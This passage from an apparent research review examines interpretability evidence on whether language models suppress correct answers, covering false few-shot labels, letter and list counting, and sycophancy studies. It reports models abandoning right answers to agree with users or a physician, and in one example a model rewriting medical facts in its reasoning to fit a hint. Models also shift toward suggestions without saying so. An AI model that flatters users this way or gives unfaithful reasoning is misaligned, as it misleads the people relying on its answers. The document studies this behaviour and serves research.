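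Sometimes the right answer loses because its probability is split between several names. If "New York" has 25 per cent, "NYC" 20 per cent and "Boston" 30 per cent, the model picks "Boston" even though the right city has a combined 45 per cent. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that the spread of probability across names distinguishes many such errors from comparable right answers. These errors became more common as instruction-tuned models grew larger. Anyone who measures only the margin between two single words could mistake this split for displacement.

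### Criteria for belief

Even if all four premises hold, it's a further question whether the model believed that Canberra is the capital. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should have learned.
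- **Coherence:** it respects logic and survives rephrasing, so a model that believes Paris is in France also disbelieves that it isn't.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when it decides what to write.

Accuracy alone is a weak test of knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was over 80 per cent accurate on simple statements of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

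A lead for "Canberra" at layer 16 falls well short of these criteria. It concerns which word comes next, and that word needn't be true. In a story where Australia has moved its capital, "Sydney" could lead at every layer even if the model has no false belief about the real country. The lead may also last only a few layers while the model computes a single word, so it looks more like a step towards an answer than a settled belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time.

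Their criterion of use suggests a better experiment. In their example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief. For Canberra, researchers could ask the model which city a visitor to Australia's parliament should fly to, then check whether changing the state for the capital changes the answer.

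Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites supporting research in which models' stated probabilities broke basic rules of probability. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the most capable models are quite consistent. A single estimated belief predicted their responses to 16 prompts asking for various judgments and decisions, with an AUC above 0.90. This consistency could help identify suppression. If one belief predicts a model's responses to 15 prompts but not its response to the one where the user disagrees, ignorance is unlikely to explain that response.

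## Correct answers lost to false examples and miscounting

When the model answered "Toronto" to a question in Chinese about Canada's capital, there was no user to please and no advantage in a false answer. The same is true of the founding experiment on late overrides, which put wrongly labelled examples in the prompt. It is also true of more recent experiments that ask models to count letters or words, where the prompt contains nothing false.

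### Fourteen tasks with the labels swapped

Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, which covered tasks such as film review sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and news topics. The models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters, and three had been instruction-tuned. Each prompt gave up to 40 labelled examples and then a new text to label. In one condition, every example had the right label. In the other, each category consistently took another category's label, so all the business stories might be labelled "Science" and all the science stories "World".

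False labels lowered accuracy, and on most datasets accuracy fell further as the number of examples grew. The models followed the false labels rather than just getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 false examples as with none.

Halawi and colleagues used a calibrated accuracy to cancel any preference for one label. With two labels, an answer counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset. An answer can therefore count as correct at layer 16 even when the wrong label is more probable, so calibrated accuracy doesn't exactly track the sign of the margin. Uncalibrated accuracy was noisier but still peaked before the output on most datasets.

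In the early layers, accuracy was much the same with right and false labels. The two curves then separated sharply at what the paper calls a critical layer, after which accuracy rose with right labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. To see which components did the damage, Halawi and colleagues switched off different parts of GPT-J after layer 16:

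| GPT-J | Accuracy, false labels | Accuracy, right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late layers removed | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Only late attention heads removed | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Only late MLPs removed | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late layers raised accuracy by 10 points when the examples had false labels and lowered it by less than 2 when the labels were correct. Removing only the late attention heads helped almost as much, and removing only the late MLPs had almost no effect, so the late heads were responsible for the lost accuracy. By the calibrated standard, at least one question in ten therefore went from right to wrong after layer 16.

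The late layers don't account for all of the harm. The full GPT-J model was 28 points less accurate with false labels than with correct ones, and it was still 16 points less accurate with everything after layer 16 removed. Some of that 16-point gap could come from the correct examples helping the model rather than the false ones harming it.

The effect also varies with the model and the wording of the prompt. The same test showed a gain of 2.7 points in GPT2-XL but only 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error. GPT-NeoX still did better on 14 of 16 datasets when stopped a few layers earlier. Of 15 prompt formats for the film reviews, ten showed accuracy rising and then falling, four did not, and one worked badly even with correct labels.

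### How an attention head copies a wrong label

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and copies what came next. A false induction head does this with a wrong label. One of their toy prompts asks the model to sort words into vegetables, sports and animals, but labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". The last word is "beet". The copying probably works like this:

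1. At each example's label, the residual stream already carries information about the word before it. The state at "sport" after "tomato" therefore also indicates a vegetable.
2. At the end of the prompt, earlier layers have identified "beet" as a vegetable.
3. A late head compares this last position with the earlier ones and attends mostly to the labels that followed vegetables. All of them are "sport".
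4. The head adds what it finds there to the last position, which raises the score of "sport" against the right label.

To find heads that carry out the third step, Halawi and colleagues gave every head a score:

PM = A_same − A_other / (K − 1)

A head's score is A_same − A_other/(K − 1), where A_same is its total attention to labels that followed words of the same category as the last word, A_other is its total attention to all the other labels, and K is the number of categories. Suppose there are three categories and the last word is a vegetable. A head that gives 60 per cent of its attention to labels after vegetables and a combined 20 per cent to labels after sports and animals scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that gives each category 30 per cent scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. In real models, the scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

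Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of its heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by 38.9 per cent on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points. Switching off five random heads barely helped. This is strong evidence, because the researchers picked the heads using only the toy task and then tested them on the 14 real datasets. But about 60 per cent of the gap remained, so other components must also contribute.

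In the fourth step, they applied the logit lens to each head's output alone. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, while random sets of five heads averaged about zero. The direction of this effect is more informative than its size, because the lens rescales each head's output as if it were the whole residual stream. The 6.5 is therefore not the amount by which a head moves the final margin.

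### A mistake or a correct reading of the task?

If 40 business stories in a row are labelled "Science", a reader might reasonably conclude that the next one should be too. Models without instruction tuning are trained to continue text, and this text would continue with "Science".

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a case where following false examples looks like a skill. They gave models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for 3+3. The answer that fits the examples is 7. After 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B followed the pattern 86 per cent of the time. When they replaced the output of six attention heads with what those heads produce on ordinary sums, the model did ordinary addition with 100 per cent accuracy. Replacing six random heads changed little.

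Ye and colleagues propose that the model first computes the ordinary sum and that these heads, all in the second half of the layers, then add one. Earlier heads detect that the answer in each example differs from the expected one, and the six heads carry this information to the new sum. Each does part of the adding, for example by promoting the next number up or suppressing the original one. If a lens showed 6 in the middle layers and 7 at the output, whether this was a late override or a late correction would depend on which number is taken as correct. The replacement test shows only that the model answers 6 without those heads, not that 6 was ever its top prediction when they were intact.

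They describe the false-label experiment in the same way, as a two-step task of classifying the text and then swapping the label. A control by Halawi and colleagues fits this description. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the intermediate layers did no better than chance, presumably because the letters have no meaning that those layers could use before taking in the examples. Halawi and colleagues cite this as evidence that the model isn't merely learning new names for the categories. That seems right about the middle layers, but it leaves open whether the later swap is a mistake.

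Inconsistent labels are better evidence of a mistake, because they give the model no consistent rule to follow. When half of the examples had right labels and half had swapped ones, or when the labels were random, GPT-J's late layers still lost right answers, and its intermediate layers outperformed its output. In the half-right prompts, the examples supported the right and swapped labels equally, so the ordinary meaning of the words should have decided the answer.

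The heads that add one also contribute to addition in base 8, where they can apply the rule incorrectly. Some sums in base 8 need an adjustment of two and others need none. Gemma adjusted 7 of 100 sums that were already right and failed to adjust more than two thirds of those that needed it.

The override is mostly a sensible inference when the labels are consistent, but at least partly an error when they are mixed. Even with consistent labels, the model may be suppressing knowledge if it would label the same text correctly without the examples. But it is then acting much like a person who answers "seven" to "three plus three" in a game where every sum comes out one too high. Ye and colleagues also warn against removing such heads to make models more truthful, since the same heads help with ciphers and other useful tasks.

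### Counting letters

A model can miscount how many times "i" appears in "distribution" even when the prompt contains no wrong answers. It receives tokens rather than letters, so it needs to have learned how each token is spelled. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 such questions. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33 per cent that guessing would give. The base Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly every question, while the base Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

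Linear probes did much better. On words held out of their training, they recovered the right count from the word's last token more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 per cent. The models therefore hold much information about spelling, but some of it is lost before they answer.

Datta and colleagues then took about 100 wrong answers from each of two models and used the logit lens to measure the probability of the answer given minus that of the right answer. They attribute the growth of this gap in the last two layers to these components:

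| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | 4 points | about 0 |
| Attention, last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP, last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The final MLP accounts for nearly all the effect in Llama, but in Qwen the final attention heads contribute slightly more. The paper concludes that these components suppress a right answer the model has already computed.

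A widening gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right numbers in the last layers doesn't establish that the model suppressed a correct count. Suppose that before the last layer "1" has a probability of 5 per cent and the right answer, "2", has 4 per cent, and that at the output they have 45 and 36. The gap has grown from 1 point to 9, but both answers have become nine times as probable and the ratio between them is unchanged. Something like this could easily happen in the last layers, where models concentrate their probability on a few words. Selecting cases where the model answered wrongly adds to the problem, because the wrong number finishes ahead in all of them and the gap must therefore open at some point, whether or not the right number ever led.

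The causal evidence is also thin. Activation patching identified one attention head in Qwen's last layer that reduced the preference for the right answer by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts being compared. But the researchers patched only from prompts on which the model already favoured the right number, so the test provides little evidence about the prompts the model gets wrong. They also didn't switch off the final MLP to see whether the model would then output the right count.

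### Ten apples

Experiments on counting words come closer to that test. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Logit lens readings from a single run showed 14 ahead at layer 22 of 28, the correct answer, 10, ahead at layers 24 and 25, and 14 ahead again after the MLP at layer 26.

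However, the lead for 10 may have been right only by coincidence, like a constant lead for option A, because the lens also showed 10 just before layer 26 when the list had 11 or 12 apples. Linear probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but each extra apple lengthened the prompt by exactly one token, so a probe could have inferred the count from the prompt's length.

Switching off the MLP at layer 26 moved the margin towards the right answer at every length tested, but for ten apples the model still answered 14. Replacing the MLP's output with its average from lists of different words changed the answer to 11. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the MLP that introduced the wrong answer never produced the right one. These MLPs push towards a wrong number, but there's little sign that they override a right answer the model had already computed. Venkatesh ran the internal tests on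 only one prompt per condition.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in larger models. It tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model miscounted, a probe still found the right number 85 to 96 per cent of the time, against about 7 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels. Reversing a late MLP's output at half strength corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, which makes the same kind of error. In a wider test on Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong. If the MLP only suppressed right answers, reversing its output wouldn't have introduced so many errors.

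There may be nothing to suppress in some of these cases. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found that the directions in which models store a count are almost perpendicular to the rows of W_U for the digits. A probe can learn to read such a direction, but the direction has little effect on the scores the model gives the digits. In Qwen3-8B, the right digit in a letter-counting task ranked around 32,000th in the vocabulary at the last layer, so it can hardly have been a leading candidate that a final component pushed down. The output step is only part of the problem. Retraining just the nine digit rows raised accuracy on a related counting task from 14 to 61 per cent when the model had to choose among digits, but the model still failed completely when it could write freely.

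### Copied labels and default numbers

The prompt affects the two kinds of failure differently. In the false-label experiment, the wrong answer comes from the examples. If they called vegetables "animal" instead of "sport", the same heads should promote "animal". In the counting experiments, the wrong answer is often a fixed default. Qwen answers "1" for most words, and Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for any list of 8 to 15 apples. The format of the list can matter more than its length. With commas between the apples, Llama-3.2-3B counted ten correctly, and the MLP at layer 26 promoted the right answer instead of the wrong one.

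The two failures also differ in whether the model can give the right answer under neutral conditions. Removing the false examples leaves an ordinary classification question, which a model can often answer. A question about the letters in a word is already neutral, and these models fail it. Most of their miscounts therefore aren't suppressed knowledge, even where a probe can read the count. Llama-3.2-3B is a partial exception because it answers correctly once commas are added. Some larger models count almost perfectly if they write out the items first, but this gives them new text to work from and doesn't show that they had a usable count before.

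Attention and MLPs can both contribute to the same error. In Qwen, the last attention layer contributes as much as the final MLP to letter-counting errors. The source of a wrong answer still matters, because an attention head that copies from examples could in principle copy from any part of the prompt, including a user's opinion, whereas a model can produce a default number without copying it from the prompt.

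## Sycophancy and the user's stated opinion

Sycophancy is an obvious case for studying suppressed knowledge, because deleting the user's opinion gives a neutral version of the same question. If the model answers that version correctly but errs when the opinion is included, it seems to have known the right answer. But most of the layer-by-layer evidence suggests that the opinion keeps the right answer from ever becoming the top prediction, rather than causing late layers to reverse it.

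### A wrong opinion before each question

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues tested seven open models of about 7 billion parameters each on plain MMLU questions and on versions that began with a user's opinion. The user's answer was always one of the three wrong options, picked at random, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Random guessing would match the user 25 per cent of the time.

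These figures don't show how often a model suppressed knowledge of the correct answer, since a model without that knowledge might also adopt the user's answer. One check is to look at the questions on which a model didn't choose the user's answer. Three options remain on those questions, so random guessing would get a third of them right. The table applies this check to prompts in which the user also claimed to be a beginner in the subject.

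| Model | Agreed with user | Correct | Correct when it didn't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 47.5% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 41.7% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 28.0% | 75% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 15.1% | 68% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 11.5% | 33% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 15.3% | 31% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 2.7% | 30% |

OPT, Pythia and Falcon do no better than chance, so they show little sign of having had knowledge to suppress. Falcon agreed with the user most often, but its agreement is among the weakest evidence of sycophancy. The other four models, all instruction-tuned, clearly knew many of the answers. The last column probably overstates how much they knew across all the questions, because a model is more likely to resist the user on questions that are easy for it.

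Wang and colleagues looked inside Llama and Qwen, the two models with the best claim to knowledge. At each layer they took the logit lens scores of the four letters and rescaled them into a Decision Score:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

Here l_x is the score of option x, l_max and l_min are the highest and lowest of the four scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The highest-scoring option always gets about 1 and the lowest gets 0. If A, B, C and D have scores of 14, 17, 12 and 13, then A gets about 0.4 and B gets about 1. Scores of 2.00, 2.03, 1.98 and 1.99 give the same result, although the differences are a hundred times smaller. A high Decision Score can therefore reflect a negligible lead.

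In Llama, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. The two versions separated at around layers 16 to 19, when the right answer gained in the plain version and the user's answer gained in the version with the user's opinion. In Qwen, the shift came at layer 22 of 28. With the opinion present, the right answer never had a strong average lead in Llama. Llama may still have switched from the right answer to a wrong one on some questions, but an average can't show how many.

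The paper also describes a second stage, in which the two runs diverge more deeply in the last layers, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their full next-word probabilities. This divergence stayed near zero until well after the letters had separated. The later rise may not be a separate stage. In the middle layers the logit lens spreads its probability over thousands of words, so two runs can favour different letters and still have almost identical probabilities overall. The divergence would rise once the model concentrated its probability on the letters, even if its preference between them hadn't changed.

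### Patching the last layer

To test whether these states cause agreement, Wang and colleagues patched activations in both directions at the layer with the largest divergence they found. In Llama, patching the state from the plain question into runs with the user's opinion cut agreement by 36 points. Patching the state from runs with the opinion into runs with the plain question raised agreement to 47 per cent.

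The patch in Llama replaced the state at layer 32, the last layer. Only the normalisation and the output matrix come after it, so replacing that state nearly replaces the answer itself. The 47 per cent is also close to the figure when the model reads the opinion in the prompt. The patch would have worked wherever in the model the agreement arose, so it doesn't support the claim that late layers override knowledge. The Qwen patch, at layer 27 of 28, has much the same problem.

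Patching at earlier layers would be more informative. If the plain state from layer 12 already restored the right answer, the opinion would have had its effect on the last position by that layer. If only states from layer 25 onwards restored it, the late layers would be much more likely to be responsible.

### A medical student and a physician

Wang and colleagues also varied the user's claimed expertise, with introductions such as "As a Novice in High-school Statistics" or "As an Expert in Abstract Algebra". They report that this changed agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model and conclude that models don't represent expertise internally. In their detailed results, however, Pythia agreed with beginners 51.3 per cent of the time and with experts 58.5 per cent, a gap of 7.2 points.

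Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a far stronger effect on questions from US medical licensing exams. After each question and its options, they added a hint that someone "thinks the answer is B". They kept the wrong letter the same but varied the person, who was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Without a hint, the three models answered roughly 60 per cent of questions correctly. With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The paper says these accuracies cover only questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, in which case the starting point would be 100 per cent and the fall even larger. Hints from people of lower rank had less effect. In Gemma, the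 chief resident's hint overturned 291 right answers, while the first-year student's overturned only 68.

Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Joswin and colleagues used ranks that everyone recognises, whereas the earlier experiment used descriptions of skill written by GPT-4o, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. Their prompts always had experts speak about their own field. Joswin and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment paired experts with unrelated questions, although its description of the prompts leaves this unclear. Their prompts also reported someone else's opinion rather than the user's own, and a model may give less weight to people who vouch for themselves.

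The results of Wang and colleagues support this last explanation. They ran a third-person version that attributed the opinion to "an expert in abstract algebra" instead of the user. In this version, the four instruction-tuned models agreed with experts 6 to 11 percentage points more often than with beginners. Llama, for example, agreed with beginners 23.9 per cent of the time and with experts 35.3 per cent. These models do respond to expertise in some prompts, so the conclusion that they don't represent it is too strong. Third-person opinions were less persuasive overall, by an average of 13.6 points.

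Even 11 points is far less than the gap between the physician and the student, and no experiment has changed the design features one at a time. But *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions the same, using about 3,000 with a right answer, mostly from mathematics and general knowledge. The suggestion came either from the user ("I think the answer might be") or from a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model abandoned a right answer for the suggested wrong one, both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

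| Model | User, direct | Professor, direct | User, with reasoning | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 50.7% | 25.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 83.9% | 8.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 50.4% | 14.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 77.3% | 23.9% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 25.1% |

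In direct answers, the professor was at least about twice as persuasive as the user in every model except Llama, where the two were equal. But the physician misled Llama more than any other model. The effect of authority appears to depend on the exact wording and subject, so it isn't generally true that expertise hardly matters or that models defer to rank.

### Erased or only outscored

Joswin and colleagues make the bolder claim that the model erases the right answer from its internal state at a "peak layer". They define this as the first layer from which the hinted letter stays at least 5 percentage points more probable than the right one. With the physician's hint, it was layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen.

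For their main evidence, they trained probes to read the right letter from runs without a hint, then applied them to questions on which the physician's hint had changed the model's answer. In Gemma, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent after the peak layer. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the probes were now picking a wrong letter fairly consistently. If they were also accurate before the peak, they read first the right letter and then the hinted one within the same run. That would be the closest thing to a late override in the research on sycophancy.

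Even a near-total failure of the probe on hinted runs wouldn't show that the right answer had been erased. The model answers the test questions correctly without a hint, so in those runs the right letter is also the letter it is about to output. A probe that had only learned to read the upcoming output would do well there and fail almost completely once the hint had changed the output. Joswin and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe and take its failure as proof that the answer hadn't just moved to a different part of the state. But they trained both kinds of probe only on runs without a hint, where neither could learn how the state represents the right answer when the model prefers another. Training a probe on the hinted runs would test the claim properly.

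One of their examples also counts against erasure. Gemma has to choose the expected urine values for a man with diabetes who has gone three days without insulin. In its written reasoning, it derives the same correct values with or without the physician's hint, but with the hint it picks the option the physician named, which contradicts those values. The medical knowledge was intact, at least in the text. In another example, Qwen did change the facts, attributing a baby's caramel-like odour to a different disease so that the hinted treatment would fit.

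Joswin and colleagues also ran what amounts to the patching test that the last layer couldn't provide. For each question they subtracted the state without a hint from the state with the physician's hint, and added the difference to the run without a hint at the peak layer:

h_plain + (h_physician − h_plain) = h_physician

The sum equals the hinted state, so this is activation patching. It changed 63 to 82 per cent of the answers to the hinted letter. In Llama, the 15 layers after the peak could attend only to a prompt without the hint. Most of the hint's effect on the last position had therefore occurred by the middle of the model.

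Adding the difference averaged over all questions changed no more answers than adding a random vector did. The paper concludes that there is no general "trust the physician" signal. A simpler explanation is that each difference mainly encodes a change from one answer letter to another. If the hint changes one answer from A to B and another from B to A, the two differences largely cancel in the average.

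The right answer rarely leads for many layers, and the depths suggest why. Rana's experiments on plain factual questions found that a model's answer takes shape at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 26 in Gemma-2-9B. The wrong suggestion takes over two layers later in each model, at layer 17 in Llama and 28 in Gemma with the physician's hint, and at layer 22 in Qwen with the user's opinion. The tasks and measures differ, so the exact match is partly luck. But the short gap fits better with two candidates competing as the model first settles on an answer than with late layers overturning a settled one.

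The order of the prompt may matter too. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, so it could affect how the model processed the question and the options. Joswin and colleagues put the hint last, so the states at the question and the options are the same with or without it. Whatever the model has computed there is still available at the last position, which makes the right answer more likely to rank first for some layers.

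### Agreement that builds across sentences

A model that writes out its reasoning can also change its answer from one sentence to the next. In the comparison of users and professors, reasoning reduced agreement in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agreement with the user rose from 8.1 to 17.2 per cent.

Feng and colleagues tracked the preference inside the three open models with tuned lenses trained on general text. (Deng found that training on the test material can hide reversals.) They subtracted the score of the suggested answer from the score of the answer the model gives without a suggestion. At the first word of the reply, this difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, with or without a suggestion. In the late layers, it rose steeply when there was no suggestion and moved towards the suggested answer when there was one. So in these averages, too, the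 middle layers held no clear preference that later layers could override.

They then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured the difference along the way. When a model would have answered independently if asked directly but agreed after reasoning, its preference shifted gradually from its own answer to the suggested one. When a model would have agreed if asked directly but answered independently after reasoning, its preference moved the other way. Part of this follows from how they sorted the examples, since each group has to end at the answer that defines it. The more informative finding is that the shift was gradual and often not apparent from the text. Models that moved away from agreement seldom mentioned the suggestion. On questions with a right answer, models that ended up agreeing most often argued for another answer, or for none, and then switched to the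 suggested one at the end.

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the individual sentences that commit a model to agreement. They wrote conversations in which a user shares some worry or personal story, asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts, a better check of knowledge than the single answer most studies rely on. At every sentence of the reasoning they let the model continue 20 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. The importance of sentence k is the drop that it causes:

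I_k = a_(k−1) − a_k

Here a_k is the share of continuations after sentence k that reach the right answer. If 16 of 20 continuations are right before a sentence and 4 of 20 are right after it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor.

In the main example, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens where tectonic plates meet. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. After the first four sentences of reasoning, the right answer leads by 5.4 in log-probability, or about 220 to 1. In the fifth sentence, the model mentions the destroyed village and writes that it is leaning towards tidal waves. The margin drops to −2.4, or about 1 to 11. The model can answer the question and still switches from right to wrong, but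 the switch happens between sentences of its written reasoning, where readers can see it.

Such commitments may be less final than the word "anchor" suggests. The model Duszenko and colleagues studied most closely was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 pieces of its reasoning, but only about 140 of those pieces contained a strong anchor of any kind. Those 140 therefore had roughly ten sycophantic anchors each, and pieces averaged about 20 sentences. For so many sentences to each cut the chance of a right answer by half or more, the chance must have recovered repeatedly in between.

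They also tested whether agreement is settled before the reasoning starts. A probe at the end of the prompt was 55 to 68 per cent accurate in the four models, where guessing gives 50. At the end of the anchor sentence it reached 73 to 78 per cent. They conclude that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome. That seems fair for the Llama model, where accuracy at the end of the prompt was 55 per cent, but less so for the smallest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its probe's accuracy rose from 68 to 77 per cent, so about two thirds of its final advantage over guessing was there before the model started writing.

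The probes may also have picked up on wording. In the Llama model, they were 15 points better than a classifier that saw only the words at telling sycophantic anchors from sentences that commit the model to the right answer. In Falcon-H1R, the word classifier was 9 points better than the probes. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that Falcon, which isn't a pure transformer, stores the signal in parts they didn't probe, but they haven't tested this.

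### Attention heads and the user's error

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* makes the strongest case that sycophantic models detect the user's error. It ranks attention heads by how much their output differs between wrong and right answers stated by a user ("I believe the answer is ... Am I correct?"), then by how much it differs between false and true statements with no user involved. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 per cent.

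Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised agreement with wrong users from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70 per cent. These heads clearly help Gemma contradict users, but the result doesn't show that the model detected the error when it agreed. The rankings average over all wrong users, and Gemma contradicted 72 per cent of them with the heads intact. The heads might respond strongly when the model contradicts a user and hardly at all when it agrees. Settling this would require comparing wrong and right users only in trials where the model agreed.

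The heads' effect on agreement also differs between models. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong user, silencing them reduced agreement by 61 points. The paper notes that factual accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, but guessing would give the same score on true-or-false questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' output with its average changed agreement by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The paper attributes this to backup routes in large models. Its layer-by-layer readings also show no sign of a late override at that size, as the gap between trials where the model resisted and trials where it agreed kept growing up to the last layer.

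Training can reduce agreement with wrong users without removing the signal. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with wrong users 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same base weights, yet most of the same heads still ranked at the top of both lists. After Mistral-7B was trained to stop agreeing, its agreement rate fell from 28 to 2 per cent, but a probe trained to detect wrong users still recognised false statements about as well as before. These results are consistent with the idea that training changes how the model uses the signal, but they don't show that the signal was present every time the model agreed with a wrong user before the training.

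*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) studied models that answered correctly and were then told, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned 41 per cent of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 52 per cent. The users hadn't proposed another answer, so the models can't simply have copied one, as they might copy false labels from examples. The attention heads that best predicted whether a model would abandon its answer were in the middle layers and attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt.

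Pushing the output of these heads away from the direction associated with retreat reduced the rates to 34 and 25 per cent. For Llama, simply instructing the model to stay truthful worked nearly as well, with 48.2 per cent accuracy after the challenge compared with 49.3 per cent for the intervention. Unlike the previous study, Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between their direction and those earlier research had linked to truthfulness. The two results are compatible because the same head can write different information in different directions. Even in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, the directions for wrong users and for false statements were similar but far from identical (average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 for the leading heads, where 1 is a perfect match). A head that reacts to "are you sure?" may carry information about the user's attitude and little about the facts.

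### Flattery or updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether sycophancy has much to do with the user's approval. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in a prompt, and usually they should. On this view, sycophancy is mostly the same general process, in which models give too much weight to an unsupported opinion.

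Researchers tested two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on hard multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly without help. They then added an endorsement of a tempting wrong option to each prompt. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's option. However, an unsupported claim was more persuasive when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

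In another test, the models were told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's wrong belief still shifted the models' answers by about as much as before. This is good evidence against calculated flattery, in which a model tells the user something it wouldn't tell someone else. But it doesn't rule out habit, since a model that was rewarded often enough for agreeing during training could keep agreeing even when the user won't see the answer.

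Giving up a right answer can be reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives C, the right answer, a probability of 60 per cent, B 15 per cent, and A and D 12.5 per cent each. The user says B. Suppose also that users are right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the three wrong options, so they name any particular wrong option 13.3 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, B now has a weight of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.090 and C has 0.60 × 0.133 = 0.080, so the model should switch to B. If it had started with 95 per cent on C and 2 per cent on B, C would still be ahead by more than ten to one.

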